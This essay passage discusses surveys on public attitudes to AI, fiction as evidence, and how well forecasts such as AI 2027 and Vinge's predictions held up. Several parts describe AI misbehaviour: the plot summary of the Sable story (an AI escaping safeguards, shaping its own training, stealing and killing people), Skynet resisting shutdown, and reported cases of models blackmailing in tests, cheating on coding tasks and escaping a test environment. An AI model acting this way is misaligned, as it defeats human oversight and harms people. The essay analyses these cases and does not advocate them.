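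*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent named something from science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. People who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else did. Those who mentioned AI getting out of control or doing serious damage scored about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale of support.

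Feelings about AI also vary between countries. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. People in richer countries were more likely to call AI worrying or futuristic, while those in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more enthusiastic. Hollywood films reach all eight countries, so they alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison is rough, though, because online panels in the poorer countries over-represent city dwellers, and Indian panellists are known for giving answers they think will please.

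More recent surveys mostly concern particular uses and effects of AI, so they don't show whether the 2019 figures have changed:

- Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers 3,513 UK residents, whom the institute asked in November 2024 about eight uses of AI.
- Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate possible developments, including "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 out of 71. The experts generally thought the developments more likely but less risky.
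- ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a 2026 survey by King's College London, in which one person in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

These ratings can't show whether films contribute to the gap between experts and the public. Experts watch films too, and they also know more about AI and often earn their living from it. Negi, Negi and colleagues did ask about science fiction cinema in a smaller survey, but all 151 respondents study at one Indian university, and the researchers call the survey exploratory.

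### Following the same people

Brewer's team got closer to a causal answer by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. They tested whether people who had watched more science fiction at the start changed their minds about AI more than others, after adjusting for earlier attitudes, politics, education and several other factors. This avoids one source of confusion about cause and effect, since attitudes in September can't have caused viewing habits in March.

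Watching science fiction made hardly any difference by itself to support for AI. People who watched it nearly every day were about 0.06 points more supportive than people who rarely watched it, on a scale from 0 to 4. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.24, so the data are consistent with a small effect in either direction. Following technology news nearly every day was associated with a 0.30-point increase in support.

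Brewer and colleagues also found that the link depended on people's other habits. Their model implies that, among people who followed technology news almost daily but seldom talked about technology, heavy science fiction viewers were more supportive than light viewers by about 0.6 points. Among people who talked about technology almost daily but seldom followed the news, heavy viewers were less supportive by about 0.75 points. News coverage at the time was mostly favourable to AI, so it may have reminded viewers of science fiction's helpful robots, while friends may have talked more about its murderous ones.

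This explanation is plausible, but few people have such lopsided habits. Adding all the combinations to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes. The method also misses old influences. If a woman saw *The Terminator* at twelve and has distrusted AI ever since, she already held that attitude at the first interview, and adjusting for it removes the effect we want to find.

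### What the experiments tested

The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can vary how much people are thinking about science fiction when they answer a question.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects views on autonomous weapons in a 2018 study, which they describe in Good Authority, a politics website. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and programmes, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The experiment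 also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that the "killer robots" label made no difference to support for a ban. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and the researchers concluded that Americans mainly fear the weapons themselves.

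This experiment randomly assigned only the reminder and the label, not whether people were science fiction fans, so the link between viewing and opposition has the same weaknesses as any other correlation. Young and Carpenter don't say in their account how large the effects were, and all the answers came from a single survey, so we can't tell how long any effect lasted.

The result for the whole sample is also consistent with a real effect among fans. If one person in ten were a devoted fan and the reminder raised opposition among fans by 20 percentage points, opposition in the whole sample would rise by only 2 points. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the survey would probably miss a 2-point rise. With only 50 fans in each half, the margin for fans alone would be about 20 points. An experiment of this size can rule out a large effect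 on the general public, but it can't precisely measure the effect on a small group.

Later experiments on autonomous weapons have mostly tested factors other than science fiction. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), for example, tests how practical considerations, such as the risk of hitting the wrong target, affect support.

A 2021 experiment by Bingaman and others, which Brewer and colleagues summarise, combined pictures with short texts. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet or the Marvel villain Ultron, beside a text about AI causing disaster. It was highest among those who saw friendly robots beside a text about social progress. A picture of Skynet can apparently reinforce an argument someone is reading, but this result may not apply to watching a full-length film.

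Experimenters have studied whole stories on other subjects. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* reports two experiments in which nearly 1,000 people read either a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme or nothing. The researchers studied awe and whether readers identified with all humanity, but not fear of AI. According to DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024), watching *Just Mercy*, a film about a wrongly convicted man, increased support for reforming the American justice system. That film tells a true story, and viewers may trust it more than they would trust a science fiction film.

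Research on climate fiction gives a better idea of how long such effects last. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to read a short story about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate stories had small effects on several beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but a month later the effects were no longer statistically significant. If the effects of AI stories fade in the same way, even reading them regularly might not change people's views much. For example, if a fifth of a story's effect remained after each month, someone who read one story a month for life would never exceed 1.25 times the effect of a single story. The effect of a film seen in childhood may well last longer than that of a short story read for a survey, though.

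Even using AI may not change people's general feelings about it very much. In April 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to have a short conversation with one, in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. The conversation had a local effect but didn't change how participants felt about AI in general. A film about an imaginary AI may not change that either.

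None of these experimenters randomly assigned people to read or watch a complete story about dangerous AI, asked how likely they thought an AI disaster was, and then asked again weeks later. Without that experiment, researchers can't establish whether films have made the public afraid of AI, and there is no sound figure for how much *The Terminator* changes anyone's estimate of the danger, or for how long. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a review of research up to 2025, Pintér (2026) finds that the effects on ordinary people are complicated and depend strongly on context. The evidence doesn't support a much more specific conclusion.

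### Do extreme stories crowd out ordinary harms?

Some scholars worry mainly that films frighten people about the wrong things. They argue that people have limited attention, and that those preoccupied with robot uprisings will neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers, has nearly the opposite complaint. It wants people to take extreme risks seriously, but Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, told Scientific American that in the early days every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She objects to the evil intentions that the picture suggests. (Whether the comparison is fair is a separate question.)

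Vicsek and Pinter's interviews give the crowding-out argument some support. They asked 60 students in Budapest, all in non-technical subjects, to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. The students easily imagined bad futures, often taken from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but their good futures were vague or offered little more than robots that wash the dishes. Fifty students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said that it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had brought it up themselves.

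But most of the students thought the films contained some truth, wildly exaggerated, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter worry that such vivid, distant dangers leave everyday problems without good stories, and that people do little about threats that seem far off. Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half after, and the later group relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. The two groups were different people, so ChatGPT may not be the only reason for the change, but the films evidently hadn't permanently kept people from thinking about everyday harms.

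The surveys are consistent with this. In Cave's study, the best-known fear was over-reliance on machines that replace people, and the fears in the 2026 King's College survey were largely about work. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested directly whether worry about catastrophe crowds out concern about immediate harms, in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Reading headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments tested headlines rather than novels, and a busy parliament may have less attention to spare than a survey respondent. Still, given these results, the popularity of extreme stories isn't enough evidence that they push out ordinary concerns.

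People who want new stories about AI disagree about what kind. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* suggested in 2018 that researchers and journalists should move beyond the usual narratives. Chubb, Reed and Cowling, whose work Vicsek and Pinter discuss, asked experts what was missing and called for realism. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious utopias, though they warn that technology companies could use hopeful stories as cover. In the conference talk *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) also asks for different narratives, but the public fears she describes are largely about jobs, and friendlier robots in films won't do much to ease them.

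The Future of Life Institute has funded hopeful stories through a contest for imagined worlds and a scriptwriting prize. The first winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, until a once-in-a-generation murder disrupts life there. Several of the Budapest students had noticed that such stories are difficult to film because films need conflict, and a future in which everyone is content has little of it.

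Goode defends existing sensational stories about AI. AI is technical and its future is uncertain, so he thinks most people need a gripping story before they will join a debate about it. Cave and colleagues suggest testing stories that give the audience an active part, because 62 per cent of their respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops.

Fiction can also give people an excuse to dismiss concerns. The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, whose work Pintér reviews, uses the term "sci-fi alibi" for when scientists avoid answering the public's worries by blaming them on films. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, and a few of their students had become more positive about AI because they found the films so overdone. The same film could frighten one viewer and make another stop taking the subject seriously, and an experiment that measured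 only fear would miss the second effect.

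## Can a story be evidence about the future?

Someone who dismisses a danger because it sounds like *The Terminator* makes much the same mistake as someone who believes in it because of the film. Both use a film to settle a question about the real world. Invented events used this way are called *fictional evidence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote his own story about a machine that kills everyone, made the best-known argument against relying on such evidence.

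### Yudkowsky's argument

When Yudkowsky tried to tell people about advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard back was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he explains why he thinks this is a bad place to start:

1. A novelist has to choose details. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a character must carry one particular weapon through the door. Yudkowsky imagines the alternative, a hero who enters an alien ship with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), a crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 per cent).
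2. The novelist chooses details that make a good story, and these may not be the likeliest ones.
3. Readers file the whole bundle under a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", so it feels like a single idea.
4. Discussion then starts from the label. Journalists ask whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and nobody asks which possibilities deserve attention in the first place.
5. The invented events come to mind easily, and people tend to think that whatever comes to mind easily is likely.

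A discussion that starts from a label takes up one specific possibility before narrowing down the alternatives. Suppose somebody has picked one of the million houses in a city, and a player has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each well-chosen question halves the number left, so twenty are enough. The first eighteen narrow the million to about four, and a player who opens with "Is it 14 Elm Road?" has skipped that narrowing. Yudkowsky thinks that asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is that kind of opening question.

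People cite the films as if they were history, even though hardly anybody believes them literally. As Yudkowsky points out, audiences didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yet people object that a clever AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, and journalists who hear about brain implants wonder whether the future will contain the Borg, the cold, half-mechanical people of *Star Trek*.

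Yudkowsky was once discussing whether brain implants would make people much cleverer when somebody mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was defending a forecast with details about a fictional character.

Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, for reasons that may or may not reflect what he expected. A story is therefore a kind of testimony, and usually a weak one. Suppose a novelist would write about a robot war with 60 per cent probability if she expected one, and 50 per cent if she didn't, because robot wars sell. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she expected one should raise it to about 12 per cent after reading the book, and even then he has only learned about her opinion.

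The claim about memory is the weakest part of the argument. Yudkowsky relied on research into priming, in which a glimpse of a word affects later judgements, and supposed that a two-hour film must do far more damage. Psychologists have since failed to repeat several well-known priming experiments, and nobody has measured how a whole film about AI affects people's estimates of the danger. But the rest of the argument still holds, because authors choose details to serve the plot regardless of how films affect memory.

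### Good-story bias

Nick Bostrom had described part of the problem five years earlier. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation replaces it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. If people get their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, they will overestimate how likely the scenarios that make good stories are. Bostrom calls this *good-story bias*.

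Bostrom's remedy is to move some probability from dramatic scenarios to boring ones, which doesn't necessarily make the future look safer. Suppose a film fan gives a 10 per cent chance to a robot war that people win, and a 1 per cent chance to extinction without a fight. Moving three percentage points from the first to the second raises the estimated chance of extinction without a fight to 4 per cent. Bostrom suggests that the correction might raise the overall estimate of existential risk.

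But the dullest story is that AI works tolerably well and nothing terrible happens, and a consistent reader would raise the probability of that outcome too. We therefore can't use good-story bias to tell whether people worry too much or too little about AI overall. Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition, and he found the research on how people judge risks ambiguous. Many researchers believed that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes, but one study he cites suggested that the public's estimates might be roughly rational.

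A good plot isn't evidence against a scenario either. If stories have made a scenario seem more likely, readers should correct only for what the stories added, and nobody knows how much that was.

### What each detail costs

Even an author with no interest in drama would struggle to predict events in detail, because a plot made of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If a plot has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that events unfold exactly as told is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent.

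| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

For a ten-step plot to have an even chance, each step must be about 93 per cent likely.

Extra detail often makes a forecast feel more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made a better story because it supplied a reason for the break.

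Multiplying the separate probabilities of a story's steps, as if the steps were unrelated, may also give a figure that is far too low, because later steps often become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. A machine that has fooled its monitors, for example, is probably good at fooling other people too.

And the 11 per cent applies only to the plot as told. Events could depart from it and still reach the same ending. Let f be the share of departures that do so. The chance of the ending is then:

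0.11 + 0.89f

The ending has a 20 per cent chance if f is 0.1, 55 per cent if f is 0.5, and 91 per cent if f is 0.9. We can't determine f from a single story, however detailed.

### What stories are good for

The best defences of fiction don't treat the plot as a forecast. One is that a story can show that a set of premises is compatible. In "Runaround", a robot obeys Asimov's Three Laws and nearly gets two men killed, although many people assume that a robot built to obey them could not put anybody in danger. One coherent counterexample, even a fictional one, is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. This is evidence only about what is possible, and its strength depends on how well the story has been checked for contradictions, because a novelist can hide one by leaving out a scene. A consistent story may also conflict with known facts, as Vinge's zones do with the light from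 the galactic centre.

A story can also expose a hidden assumption. Someone writing a safety proposal can suggest that two AIs watch each other without mentioning that they might cooperate. D. F. Jones had to decide what Colossus and Guardian would do once they could talk. Yudkowsky objects that authors must fill in details they don't know, but having to do so also makes fiction useful, because someone making an abstract forecast can stay vague about who controls the off switch. Finding such a gap is a good reason to trust the proposal less, but it isn't evidence that real systems would collude. Researchers have to test those systems to establish that.

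A concept from a story helps people think, but it isn't evidence about the future. Vinge's "programmer-archaeologist" names a job that some people already do, and a name can't be true or false. Concepts from fiction can also bring unwanted associations, as the Borg do.

Readers can also use fiction to rehearse a decision. Anyone about to install software from an unknown source could learn from the Straumli team, who never asked where their safety advice was coming from. A military war game differs slightly because real people make the choices, so their behaviour is some evidence of what they would do under pressure, while a novel contains only the author's guess.

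Reagan used *WarGames* sensibly in this respect, since he took only a question from it.

### Is *The Terminator* a fair comparison?

When asked about *Terminator 2* on a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She described robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. In 2018 Yudkowsky complained that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said that nobody on his side expected machines to become nasty spontaneously. Eden also calls Skynet malevolent, and says that some critics attribute film plots to researchers who have taken care to reject them.

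The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum contributor skluug went back to the dialogue in the *Terminator* films and found instrumental convergence but no hatred. Skluug is right about the motive, and some of the people who reject the comparison between AI risk and the films seem to have misremembered them. The speech about humanity being a plague comes from *The Matrix*. According to skluug, the case for taking AI risk seriously needs only two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The films seem plausible for the same two reasons.

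The rest of the plot fits less well:

| In the films | In the arguments about AI risk |
|---|---|
| Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off | Close match |
| Skynet becomes self-aware | Not needed |
| One system becomes lethal almost at once | Yudkowsky expects something like this, but others expect many systems to gain power gradually |
| People fight robots for decades and can win | Poor match, because a superintelligence would be unlikely to allow a fair fight |
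| A robot travels back in time | No match |

skluug accepts that the war is too even, and concludes that the real risk would be worse than *Terminator*. That may be right about how bad the outcome would be, but the film also suggests the wrong remedy. Someone who pictures a war will think about soldiers and weapons, when the useful work has to happen before anybody gives the machine that much power.

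Other scenarios are harder to classify. In an article for Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews drew on two scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *Terminator*. In one, AIs seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that he had meant to include control of the military, so this scenario is closer to the film than Matthews suggested.

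Part of the dispute is about tactics. skluug thinks campaigners are failing to use a famous story, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which came out as politicians were beginning to support the search for dangerous asteroids. But Ord doubted that other causes could repeat this success. Astronomers had also recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, which gave the asteroid campaign better support than a film could.

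In skluug's view, people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. That is probably part of the reason, but people also write stories about things that don't exist, such as vampires. The resemblance to a film doesn't make either of skluug's premises more or less likely.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devoted one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story. Scott Alexander retells it in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In outline:

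1. A company called Galvanic tests a new AI, Sable, by running it on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems.
2. Sable's thinking drifts into a form that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise, and it starts to plan its escape.
3. It influences its own further training, so the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public shares its aims. Copies of that version help Sable to get out.
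4. Sable steals money, recruits human helpers and sabotages rival companies.
5. It releases a virus that causes cancer. People give it enormous computing power to look for cures, and let AI take over the work of the sick.
6. Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people. It kills them directly, or they die as a side effect of its industry.

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story isn't a prediction. They agree that a few choices make any particular path very unlikely, but they think the outcome is easier to predict than the route, because "many paths lead to the same destination". In the terms used above, they are claiming that f is close to 1. Another page, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, describes the story as an attempt to make the arguments in the first part of the book more vivid. Those arguments are that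 capable AIs will develop drives of their own, that the drives will be strange, and that even a small difference from what people want could make an AI prefer a world without them.

The needs of storytelling clearly affected the plot. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic is fairly careful so that Sable faces a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they slowed Sable's rise because a faster one would have felt less plausible in fiction, although they think it could happen. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of distortion in 2007. They do disclose it, however, and they call the ending their best guess given what is physically possible.

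Alexander, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent, objects more specifically to the plot's reliance on a new technique that makes Sable much smarter the more chips it uses. He calls this a "deus ex machina", because it replaces a gradual contest between many AIs with the sudden rise of one, which Yudkowsky and Soares already expected. He also finds the story needlessly dramatic compared with *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on.

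A 40-minute video version by AI in Context drops that technique. According to AI in Context's list of changes, the video's Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly, much as a scaled-up version of current models might. AI in Context says a risky scenario may not need any major breakthrough. The video answers part of Alexander's objection, but it is poor evidence that f is high, because the people who changed the details also controlled the ending.

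Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object to the book's whole method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world. They complain that the chapter on why AIs would have alien goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI called Mink, but contains almost no research on real systems. They also argue that no observation of today's AI could refute the theory. If an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it may be hiding its real aims, just as one could suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

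Barnett and colleagues also give reasons to think f is low. Companies have made language models much easier to control by releasing them, noticing problems and correcting those problems in the next version. Since AIs will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, people should get plenty of chances to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think these corrections may not work on more powerful AIs. Engineers can only test their methods on AIs too weak to overpower humanity, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could.

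A defender who signs as S.K. answered the essay point by point. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk and restates the book's argument without them, in a sentence or two for most chapters. In this restatement, the Sable chapters are one example of how an AI might win. S.K. adds that no existing AI could survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking them now.

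The restatement succeeds as a defence of the book, because the argument would be just as strong if Yudkowsky and Soares had left Sable out. For the same reason, the story isn't evidence for their conclusion. S.K.'s other reply only partly works. If a hostile AI would behave well until it could win, its good behaviour today doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support it either. The cookies are different because people have shared food at work countless times and very rarely poisoned it, whereas superintelligent machines have no record.

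The theory is at least partly testable, though. If training produces motives that nobody intended, weaker AIs should sometimes fail to hide them. The book's online material lists six kinds of misconduct by real models, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are human rather than alien. S.K. counters with the example of a ChatGPT model that became obsessed with spirals. One reader of the essay thought this dispute was irrelevant, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

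The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence than the Sable story that an AI can escape a test environment and attack outside computers, but it doesn't show that an AI would do so to pursue its own aims.

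## How well has science fiction anticipated real AI?

Some of the futures that writers imagined are now in the past, so readers can compare them with what happened, but few novels give dates and few novelists claimed to be forecasting. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* entry calls the idea that science fiction is a literature of prediction the most widespread false belief about the genre. It credits H. G. Wells with predicting the tank and Robert Heinlein with pocket phones, but estimates that for every correct prediction a dozen were wrong, or correct only on a generous reading. It is especially critical of the genre's record on computers, saying that writers were so busy with robots that they missed the transistor and caught up with the computer only once it was becoming common.

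### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The best-known attempt at a count concerns what three novelists said when they weren't writing fiction. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining readers, not for having been right. Arb Research, a small consultancy, did the work in about eight weeks:

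1. It gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction. It took no predictions from their stories.
2. It searched the files for predictions, partly with software and partly by hand.
3. It worked with contractors to mark each prediction as clearly right, clearly wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss.
4. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient guess with no trend behind it.
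5. It offered $5 for every cell of the spreadsheet that a critic could get changed.

Karnofsky counted about half of Asimov's long-range predictions as correct, a similar share of Clarke's, and nearer 35 per cent of Heinlein's. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, calls their records not great but not terrible.

In 1964 Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would study documents and read passages from books on a phone screen. He also thought that robots would exist by then but would not be common or very good, which was about right. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. Several of his correct predictions were that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

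Karnofsky found this record mediocre but far from hopeless. The three men mostly seemed to guess off the cuff and gave no probabilities and little argument, so he thought that people who study AI forecasts carefully should do better. He argued that even a record like Asimov's would be good enough to make warnings about AI worth taking seriously.

The programmer Dan Luu thinks Karnofsky graded too generously. Luu had graded the futurists on a Wikipedia list and found their records dismal, with 7 per cent accuracy for Ray Kurzweil, 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for Patrick Dixon. Several others had made predictions too vague to grade.

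Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about near misses, which Karnofsky left out and Luu counts as misses. A writer with 40 correct predictions, 40 wrong ones and 20 near misses scores 50 per cent under Karnofsky's rule and 40 per cent under Luu's. Luu also objects that some of the successes weren't predictions. Arb gave full marks to a passage saying that computers "may well" help human creativity, and to a series of questions about what they might do to professional sport.

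Luu is right about those passages, but he concedes that the three novelists still score well above the futurists he assessed when near misses count as errors. An accuracy figure also means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. In Luu's results, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

Arb's figures describe the novelists and not their novels. Asimov expected poor robots in his essay and filled his fiction with excellent ones.

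### Vinge's dates

Luu found that the better predictors knew their subjects in depth, which should favour Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science. Vinge also committed himself to dates, though the two forecasts in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) don't quite agree. In the abstract, he predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. In the main text, he says he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated the 2005–2030 range in a talk to AI researchers and said he stood by it.

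| What Vinge expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Wrong, unless "means" covers chips and methods that might later be enough |
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 | Right, but easy |
| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Still open |
| Amplifying people will be easier than building AI | Wrong so far |
| Confinement can't hold a superhuman mind | Untested, though weaker systems have got out |
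| Without a singularity, hardware will level off in the early 2000s | Hardware partly levelled off, but AI kept improving |

By Vinge's definition, the singularity requires a mind greater than any human's, and no public system has shown that level of ability across nearly every kind of thinking. Sam Altman says the singularity is already here, so he would presumably mark the third row as right.

Vinge expected computers to amplify human intelligence, and this is the most interesting of the failed predictions. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and Garry Kasparov played a match of that kind in 1998. The best chess programs now gain little from a human partner, and brain implants are still mostly experimental medicine. Vinge could be given some credit because language models were trained on text from the internet, which he described as the fastest-moving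 of his projects and the one that might reach superintelligence first. These models are more like a network full of human writing than like the machine I. J. Good imagined, which would be designed from scratch. But Vinge was thinking of a network that included its users, so it is hard to know how much credit he should get.

The hardware prediction in Vinge's essay was meant as a sign that no singularity was coming. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Engineers instead put more processors on each chip, which turned out to suit the training of neural networks very well. Someone checking the essay's predictions in 2008 might reasonably have concluded that the golden age without runaway intelligence had begun.

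### *AI 2027* and its authors' marks

Scenario fiction should be easier to score because its writers deliberately supply dates. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain. Its systems learn to automate coding and then AI research, and they become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AIs kill nearly everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and people survive.

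Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Jasmine Sun that most fiction tries to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. His team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and when they reached an ending they discarded the draft and started again. *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

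Writing forwards like this makes it harder to start from a favourite disaster and work backwards. It doesn't remove the writers' assumptions, and they prepared their supporting research alongside the scenario, not before it. Like any detailed plot, a story with so many dated steps was almost certain to go wrong somewhere. So the writers mostly measure how fast the world is moving along their path, where a score of 1 means exactly on schedule.

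In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which came out in February, they put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. These are some of the items behind that figure:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
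| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score rose 2.5 points from its starting level of 72 per cent, compared with a rise of 13 points in the story. The story's writers commented on its descriptive passages but did not score them. They thought the race was closer than they had imagined, with the top company leading by 0 to 2 months rather than the 3 to 9 months they had given OpenBrain.

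If events continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. The original date is 32 months after the story's publication, and 32 divided by 0.65 is about 49 months. The AI Futures Project also gets mid-2029, then moves its estimate to mid-2030 because it expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

The 65 per cent figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from averaging within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. The choice of baseline also matters. The length of coding task that an AI can usually finish was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, because that curve contained an error.

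The authors also assessed their own work fairly strictly, admitting that some of the passages that held up were already true when they wrote them. They had expected no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but they listed a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

Their prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored badly, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The actual speed-up may have caught up with the prediction since. In the scenario, AI speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. METR's estimate covers only one company, uses a different measure and has a wide margin of error, but the story's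 central claim looked better in November than in February.

One sceptic, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), had helped to write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*. It had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Outside the project, Inference Magazine's reviewer recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI companies' own culture and tries to win readers over to a millenarian view.

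Admirers point to Kokotajlo's earlier 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the old post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. That is impressive, but people remember the post because it did well, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that did badly.

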